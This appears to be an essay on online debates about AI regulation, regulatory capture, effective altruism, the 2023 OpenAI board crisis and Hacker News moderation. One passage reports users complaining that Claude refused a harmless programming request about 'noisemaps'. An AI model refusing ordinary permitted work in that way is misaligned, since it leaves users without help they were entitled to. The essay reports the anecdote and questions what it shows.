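The same goes for reassurance from people who profit from selling AI, and for the engineer who drafted the letter to senators, since the engineer's employer would have had to pay for compliance. The engineer may still have been right about how licences would affect small companies.

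### The case for dealing with present harms

Present-harms advocates and accelerationists both accused the labs of regulatory capture, but they wanted nearly opposite things from government. The present-harms advocates feared a few companies would use talk of extinction to escape rules on what they were already doing. They wanted more regulation, aimed at discrimination, working conditions, fraud and corporate power.

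The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders put this case well in *AI Risks* (2023). They pointed to biased policing, hiring systems that rated résumés with feminine-coded language lower, and low-paid contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI. People can see why these harms matter without a theory of superintelligence, and the harms have identifiable victims and known remedies. Schneier and Sanders proposed more transparency, legal accountability for companies, and a publicly run AI project to compete with private ones.

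They also worried about regulatory capture. They thought the regulation Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg supported would be costly to follow and would protect the leading companies from startups. Meanwhile, in Europe, large American companies were asking lawmakers to exempt their general-purpose systems from the strictest rules.

Commenters in the May thread had similar concerns. One feared how a police officer already inclined to racism might use an AI trained on biased data, and wanted regulation wherever public institutions used the technology. Another listed impersonation scams, misinformation, severe economic displacement and wrong answers with legal consequences. This commenter worked in AI but welcomed "thoughtful regulation".

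The disagreement with doomers was mainly about where attention should go. Bender, quoted in Ng's June letter, called AI doomsaying a distraction from real harms such as surveillance and data theft. Legislators have limited time, and a committee that spends a year on runaway machines may never get to privacy law. But the commenters didn't show that this had happened, which would require an example of a rule on present harms that failed because of the extinction debate. Schneier and Sanders themselves wrote that a civilization ought to be able to tackle more than one problem at a time.

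Some measures would help with both present harms and catastrophic risks. An outside audit, for example, could check a model for racial bias and test whether it would help someone make bioweapons. But a ban on biased hiring software would do nothing about a system that got out of control in a laboratory before it became a product.

The same problem affects a compromise that attracted people from several camps, which was to regulate specific harms and uses rather than AI itself. In May, one commenter wanted Congress to address the harm directly: "Want to protect people's employment? Just do that!" The commenter thought laws on surveillance and infrastructure should work the same way, without treating AI as a special category. Ng and LeCun made a related distinction between regulating applications, such as a medical device, and regulating the underlying model. Regulating applications is a sensible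 way to deal with a bad medical device, but it assumes that the serious danger comes from a particular use, which doomers deny.

### The case for acceleration

Accelerationists focused on what the world would lose if AI developed slowly. A commenter in the November thread on Altman's firing thought AI would be so good for humanity that "shackling it" was silly, and wanted researchers left alone until there was something substantial for policy to address. The argument is serious if AI brings better medicine and cheaper goods, because a delay hurts the people who would have benefited, even though nobody can name them.

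The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the fullest statement of this position in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published on the site of his firm, a16z, in June 2023. He borrowed an economists' story about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was wicked, while bootleggers profited by selling it illegally. Andreessen compared sincere doomers to the Baptists, and company heads who want protection from competitors to the bootleggers. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, and cited the banking reforms after the 2008 crisis, which had promised to deal with banks that were too big to fail but, he wrote, left them much larger.

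Andreessen conceded that it wasn't enough to attack people's motives, but he then did so repeatedly, describing AI safety experts as "paid to be doomers" and AI risk as a cult. Disconnect questioned his motives in turn, observing that enthusiasm for AI would raise the value of AI companies, which his firm backs.

His better arguments don't depend on who is paid. He argues that hacking, theft and making bioweapons are already crimes, so governments can enforce those laws and ban new misuses as they appear, and that defenders can use AI too. He also argues that because AI is only mathematics and code, stopping its spread would require surveillance severe enough to destroy the society it was meant to protect. This last claim is strongest for small models that run on ordinary computers and weaker for the largest training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that are hard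 to hide. The point about criminal law is weak where one crime could kill millions, because prosecution would come too late to save them.

Commenters in May argued about openness along similar lines. One wanted as much open source and wide adoption as possible, arguing that people learn what a technology can do by using it and that restrictions would push development underground. Someone replied by imagining a drug company's publicist making the same speech. People who take an untested medicine don't learn from the experience whether it is safe. Open weights do let outsiders study a model without the developer's permission, so the public depends less on the labs' own account of the danger. But a release can't be reversed if somebody later finds a dangerous ability.

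The other main argument concerned China. Andreessen called Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk of all and proposed that the West develop the technology as fast as it could. A May commenter called it "a fool's errand" to expect every government to agree on rules. In the November thread, another commenter cited an article by one of OpenAI's directors, arguing that China was too far behind for American regulation to give it the lead. A critic called that a big gamble, because China's weakness might be temporary while regulations tend to last for decades. The critic added that the Chinese were experts at copying Western technology, and someone else objected to the idea that a billion people could only copy.

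The critic had a point about timing. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But a small gap can support different policies. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years, far longer than America's lead, and so required a deal with China. He wanted an immediate pause to gain time and show that the United States was serious.

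The China argument is also hard to reconcile with the argument for openness, since publishing the weights of the best American models seems unlikely to keep China behind. Ng acknowledged that some people in Washington wanted to restrict open source for that reason, but he answered that slowing AI would do humanity too much harm and that most countries would fall behind if open models disappeared. His answer is consistent, but it no longer treats staying ahead of China as the main goal.

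### How the companies behaved later

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 attempt to impose binding safety rules on developers of the largest models. Altman also reversed his position on licensing. Peter Wildeford, quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, noted that during Donald Trump's second term Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Wildeford guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. The 2023 proposal could still have been self-interested, but it looks less like a long-term plan to shut out competitors, because the leading labs did not keep asking for licences.

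Commenters were still making the capture argument on Hacker News in June 2026, in response to an essay in which Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of powerful models and for the government to have the power to block dangerous ones. One found it predictable that the leading company wanted the state to hold back its competitors. Another thought the plan would in effect make open-weight models illegal, because it required companies to protect their weights from theft. But one commenter considered it normal and healthy for companies to propose rules for their own industry, and another was baffled that so many replies ignored the danger itself.

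In October, critics attacked Anthropic from the other side. Politico had published a confidential bill that the company was circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The bill would also override some state laws, and it set no licensing standards for the evaluators who would check the models.

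Safety advocates considered Anthropic's draft bill weaker than the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft read as if business interests had won out over concern for safety. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws. Its head of federal affairs said the draft put into legal language ideas that the company had advocated for months and did not include everything it wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

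The bill is good evidence that a safety-minded company may shape regulation to suit itself. It only weakly supports the 2023 theory that labs exaggerate the danger to obtain heavy rules that only they can afford, because weak checks and a high bar for blocking a model would help Anthropic's competitors too.

A month later, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model (the long first stage of training) from November to January. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei said the delay was for better security for the model's weights and better alignment. He called six weeks very substantial when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic warned of danger only to hinder its competitors, we would not expect it to delay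 its own model while they carried on.

The delay doesn't remove the suspicion entirely. The essay also proposed principles for legislation, which included testing, auditing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company that has already slowed down has a commercial reason to want a law that slows everyone else, whether or not the danger is real.

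## Hostility to LessWrong and effective altruism, and how moderators responded

Hacker News commenters who distrusted LessWrong and effective altruism accused their followers of sincerely believing something dangerous, whereas those who distrusted the AI companies accused them of greed. The dispute took on practical importance in November 2023, when two OpenAI directors with ties to effective altruism helped fire Sam Altman.

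### A cult, a utopia or a story

In the main November thread on the firing, one commenter wrote that utopian ideologies are good only for justifying murder, that the "AI utopia" would be no different, and that readers should "De-radicalize yourself while you still can." Someone supported this by citing the tens of millions of dead in the Soviet Union and Mao's China. Others replied that Marx had never promised the end of every human problem, and that Christianity would fail the same test. By then nobody was discussing AI. The accusation is an odd one to make against doomers, who expect AI to kill everyone, and it applies at least as well to accelerationists.

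In early 2025 the Hacker News user hollerith argued that Yudkowsky had started as an enthusiast and become pessimistic as he learned more about AI. hollerith quoted him writing in 2000 that any happy ending possible for humanity "lies in the Singularity". A plan from about the same time aimed to build a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Another user thought Yudkowsky had simply found that prophecies of doom brought him more money and worship for less work. But according to hollerith, the investor Peter Thiel, his biggest donor at the time, reacted to the change by cutting off most of his support, and nobody had yet shown that predicting doom could raise money.

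hollerith suspected that most people who called LessWrong a cult were making "lazy ad-hominems" because they had a stake in the AI industry or an attachment to technological progress. This is also a remark about motives, so it has the fault it complains of. The principle behind it is still right. An argument that training cannot fix a machine's goals is as good or as bad when it comes from a cult as when it comes from a university. In the same exchange, a user who insisted that their predictions about AI were correct got the reply, "How very zizian of you." The Zizians were a small offshoot of the rationalist community whom the authorities have linked to several killings. The reply didn't touch the predictions.

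The community matters when people have to rely on its judgement because they can't check each step of an argument themselves. Someone asked to accept a 90% chance of doom on trust, or to give a member of the community a seat on a company's board, can reasonably ask how the community arrives at its beliefs. A later commenter, who described how hard it had been to leave the rationalist world, made the cult accusation specific enough to examine. The commenter listed isolation, strong defences against outsiders, apocalyptic stakes, and a doctrine that is formally valid but "leaks in hard-to-notice ways". Those conditions are easier to find in a small group that lives together than on a public forum, where outsiders can reply.

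Critics also said that the movement mistook fiction for evidence. Yudkowsky was an easy target for this criticism because he had written a very long Harry Potter fan fiction to teach LessWrong's ideas. A later commenter, who had remembered rationalists as writers of "wordy fan fiction", compared the news of the killings to learning that the pulp novelist L. Ron Hubbard now ran a religion.

In the November 2023 thread, one commenter complained more specifically that AI goes rogue in novels because there would be no story otherwise, while in reality hundreds of millions of people had used language models with no known physical harm. Another asked whether society should start preparing for superintelligence only after it had appeared. The safety record was a fair answer to anyone frightened of ChatGPT, but not to doomers who feared a later machine.

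Effective altruism's more recent embarrassment was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the movement's most famous adherent. A jury convicted him of fraud on 2 November 2023, fifteen days before Altman's firing. A commenter that month called the movement's ideas "a series of just-so stories with a veneer of math". Much later, another conceded that Bankman-Fried had probably believed he would do great good with the money he misappropriated. This is more damaging to the movement than calling him a hypocrite, because it suggests that its reasoning helped him excuse the theft. The FTX case is a good reason to doubt how well the movement chose its heroes and checked their conduct, but it has no bearing on whether an AI would keep the goals its makers intended.

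Some of the hostility came from using AI products. One commenter called Anthropic's founders, former OpenAI employees who cared about safety, "insane" because the company's chatbot, Claude, refused harmless requests. Another posted Claude's refusal to suggest a programming project using "noisemaps". A third user asked Claude the same question and got six ideas, mostly about noise pollution. Two conversations can't show how often Claude refused, because chatbot replies are partly random. An over-cautious chatbot also doesn't show that its makers are wrong about later systems.

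### The board that fired Altman

*Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that two of the four directors left on OpenAI's board had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had previously worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes. Tasha McCauley sat on the British board of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's projects. Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman by themselves. The other two directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

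The board also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman, and he resigned within hours. More than 700 employees then threatened to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor. When Altman returned, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his.

A commenter in the main thread thought that safety-minded directors would benefit society as much as "putting Green Peace in charge of the development of nuclear power". Greenpeace opposes nuclear power altogether, but Toner and McCauley had not acted as if they wanted no product at all, since OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 while they were directors. Another commenter saw a lesson about giving power to "laymen" who knew nothing of a company's operations. That was unfair to Sutskever, one of the best-known researchers in the field, but the outside directors did lack his expertise.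 Someone replied that OpenAI had presumably appointed them to do what they did. When a commenter objected to "NGO types" on the board, another pointed out that OpenAI was a non-profit and that many charities own businesses, such as the Girl Scouts' cookie business.

OpenAI's structure explains much of the disagreement. A non-profit controlled the company that sold ChatGPT, and the non-profit's directors had a duty to its mission rather than to investors. In a thread on the resignation of three senior researchers, the user mirzap called the firing "incredibly irresponsible" and predicted that somebody would fire the board. Others asked who could, since a non-profit has no shareholders. One commenter called the directors "Hypocrites and virtue signallers" who had discovered their principles only after making billions. Another asked how the directors stood to gain, because three of the four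 had no financial interest in OpenAI.

mirzap conceded that nobody had the power on paper, but said that pressure from the public and investors could work just as well. Another commenter had guaranteed that Microsoft was really in charge and that the board would be gone within a month. Others pointed out that Microsoft had no seats on the board. The prediction was still mostly right. The defenders of the board understood its legal powers better than its critics did, and the critics were better at guessing how much those powers would count for once the staff threatened to walk out.

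Even some of the board's admirers thought it had handled the firing badly. In a later November thread about The New York Times' report on Toner, a commenter made the broader objection that most boards answer to someone outside themselves. Someone replied that a non-profit answers to the tax authorities for its mission. Tax authorities can punish the misuse of charitable money, but they are very unlikely to judge whether a chief executive has been honest with the directors. OpenAI's founders had protected the board from investors without giving anyone else a practical way to correct it.

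One commenter concluded that employing people who worry about safety is risky for an AI company, since the best of them will "scuttle your company from the inside". A complaint from within the movement was nearly the opposite, that effective altruists had been too accommodating to Altman until the last moment. In December 2023, a commenter in *Sam Altman Open AI discussion thread*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that effective altruists had tried to "play politics" with him. The commenter argued that they had given him money and credibility in exchange for a board seat without good reason to trust him, then mostly avoided criticising him, and finally fired him without warning or a chance to explain himself.

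### Toner's remark about OpenAI's collapse

The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders warned the directors that the company might collapse without Altman. Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the board's mission to ensure that the company created AI that "benefits all of humanity". One commenter in the thread on the report took this to mean that she "simply wants OpenAI to die for humanity's sake". Another called it "Corporate suicidal ideation".

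Neither reading follows from her words. A hospital trustee might say that closing an unsafe hospital could be consistent with its mission, without wanting it closed. Other commenters quoted the charter in which OpenAI says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". In it, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most work) and to help that rival instead. Investors, customers and staff could all have read the charter, and one commenter observed that nobody had objected when OpenAI published it.

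A critic asked how destroying OpenAI could fulfil a mission to have "that very company" create beneficial AI. But under OpenAI's charter, the mission is also fulfilled if the company's work helps others create it.

The practical objection, that less careful competitors might take OpenAI's place if it collapsed, is harder to answer. Directors who wanted to slow the technology would also have handed much of the best team in the field to Microsoft, which was ready to hire them and had no non-profit board to restrain their work. One defender said that commercial success draws in money and competitors, so a smaller OpenAI might slow everyone down. That could have been true a few years earlier, but by November 2023 everyone in the industry had seen what ChatGPT could do, and removing one company would not have changed that.

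Another commenter pointed out that Altman's supporters were the ones threatening to shut OpenAI down if they did not get their way, while the board wanted to remove him and carry on. That was the board's original plan, but the directors had antagonized the people the company could not do without, and seem to have been unprepared for the reaction.

### What commenters did not yet know

On the first evening, people knew little beyond the board's announcement that Altman had not been consistently candid. They guessed at a secret sale to Microsoft, losses on ChatGPT subscriptions, a shortage of chips, a personal scandal and the intervention of "three letter agencies". Many on both sides assumed the firing was about safety.

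Four days later, The New York Times reported another motive. Toner had co-written a paper comparing how AI companies demonstrate their commitment to safety. It criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic for delaying the release of Claude, though it also gave OpenAI some credit for publishing GPT-4's risks and said that hardly anyone had noticed Anthropic's delay. Altman reprimanded her, and senior people at OpenAI discussed whether she should leave.

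A commenter in the thread on that report explained why one seat on the six-member board mattered. If Altman, Brockman and Sutskever voted together, they would tie with Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. Without Toner, they would have had a three-to-two majority, enough to appoint new directors who agreed with Altman. With Sutskever on their side, Altman's opponents had four votes to two and could fire Altman first.

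On LessWrong, someone objected that if Sutskever had already changed sides, Toner was safe and nobody needed to hurry. But Sutskever's vote was not secure, and within days he said he regretted his part in the firing. The theory explains the haste without a dispute over extinction, but it depends on guesses about how each director would have voted.

More details emerged after most people had stopped commenting. The New Yorker reported in December that some directors thought Altman had misrepresented their views to one another while trying to remove Toner. A person familiar with Altman's side admitted that he had been "ham-fisted" but denied that he had manipulated anyone. Time and The Washington Post reported that senior leaders at OpenAI had taken complaints about his behaviour to the board. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review. According to the summary, the firm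 found that the board had removed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, and that his conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI did not release the full report.

These accounts weaken the story that believers in AI doom wrecked a company for their faith as much as the story that the board heroically stopped a dangerous machine. The directors had said almost nothing, so other people guessed at their reasons. One LessWrong commenter thought opinion on Hacker News and elsewhere had visibly shifted each time a plausible explanation came out.

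### Rules, flags and public rebukes

In *New Hacker News Guideline*, Altman (2015), then president of Y Combinator, told users to "avoid gratuitous negativity", meaning criticism that adds nothing of substance and meanness of every kind. Under the more specific guidelines in place as of May 2026, users should reply to the argument "instead of calling names" and respond to the strongest plausible interpretation of a comment. They should not sneer, "including at the rest of the community", or post shallow dismissals, especially of other people's work.

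Under that wording, a user may call the firing irresponsible but not call the directors hypocrites and virtue signallers. The rules also allow criticism of LessWrong, so a commenter may explain how isolation and apocalyptic stakes can warp a group's thinking, but just calling LessWrong a cult is name-calling. In about March 2026, dang described sneering as "reliably a marker of bad comments and worse threads".

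Users do much of the enforcement themselves by flagging comments, and moderators don't always know why they do it. In the June 2026 thread on Amodei's policy essay, as frontpage shows it, a user asked why their comment accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture had been flagged despite its positive score. dang answered that other users had flagged it and "We can only guess why". He suggested they had found it snarky, but he judged that it wasn't an extreme case and turned the flags off. In the same thread he told another user not to post "unsubstantive comments", regardless of "who is a goober". Flags can therefore hide an unpopular opinion that breaks the rules only slightly, unless a moderator notices and reverses them.

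Moderators also lower the ranking of some stories by hand, separately from the software's penalty for heated threads. In about January 2023, dang explained that they do this to most complaints about companies because these are repetitive and contain little new information. That June, when users were protesting against Reddit's management, he counted more than 500 threads about Reddit in three weeks, with over 25,000 comments. He wrote that the difficulty was telling "significant new information apart from significant new drama". When a user asked why moderators had changed the weighting without notice, he replied that they don't give notice of such changes. Moderators faced the same difficulty in sorting news from drama during OpenAI's crisis five months later, since every resignation was both.

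Hacker News has a policy of moderating less when a story is about a company funded by its owner, Y Combinator, and Reddit was one of the first of these. A complaint about such a company should stay higher on the page than the same complaint about another company, but the moderators still intervene. In January 2023, dang said that because users were tired of complaints about Y Combinator's startups, the moderators had begun to push them further down than before, though perhaps not as far as complaints about other companies.

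It is unclear how far this policy covered OpenAI, which had not gone through Y Combinator's usual startup programme but was co-founded by Altman while he was running Y Combinator. People outside the moderation team also cannot check whether the moderators followed the policy in a particular case. In about October 2024, olalonde submitted an article, *The AI startup drama that's damaging Y Combinator's reputation*, which alleged that Hacker News had manually buried a post critical of its owner. dang replied by restating the policy.

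At about the same time, dang wrote that people with strong political feelings become certain the site is against them because they generalise from the comments they happen to notice. He cited users who had called Hacker News a haven for the alt-right and "the libertarian tech bro site". Something similar could easily happen to a doomer who remembers every joke about cults, or an accelerationist who remembers every warning. This would explain why opposite sides feel persecuted, but it can't show that a particular complaint of bias is wrong.

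### Generated comments and an overloaded server

Hacker News also had to deal with comments written by AI. In December 2022, less than a month after ChatGPT came out, dang wrote that the site had never allowed bots or generated comments, even though the written guidelines did not mention them. The moderators had already banned a few accounts and accepted that they would make some mistakes. Dang thought the best remedy was for people to write comments so thoughtful that nobody would wonder whether ChatGPT had produced them.

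A user in that discussion tested the others by posting replies written with OpenAI's software. They quickly became suspicious of the wordy, empty style. When one of them said so, the user insisted in another generated reply, "I am a real person". The user then confessed and told the others they had passed. But a commenter worried that people writing in a second language, who know fewer idioms, would also look like bots.

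Around March 2023, dang asked users to flag generated comments and email the moderators. In August 2025, dang was still reluctant to add the ban on such comments to the guidelines, partly because the technology was changing fast and partly because users were handling the problem well. By May 2026, the guidelines forbade generated and AI-edited comments. Calling someone a bot can also break the rules, because people have long used the word as an insult.

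A moderator asked people to read the November 2023 thread in a private browser window because the site's "poor single-core server process has smoke coming out its ears". The moderator had originally asked them to log out, but then they would have had to log in again. The moderator also put fewer comments on each page, so readers had to click "More" to see the rest. These measures kept the site running and did not address conduct, but they may have affected the argument a little, because people who read only the first page saw fewer of the replies.

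dang did not consider spam or deliberate troublemakers the hardest part of the job. Willison (2024) quoted his remark from that February that the harder problem was "lame and/or mean comments by otherwise good users" who don't intend them that way or realise what they are doing. Users are good at flagging bad actors, he thought. A flag doesn't tell well-meaning people what they did wrong, however, which is a good reason for a moderator to reply in public and quote the rule.
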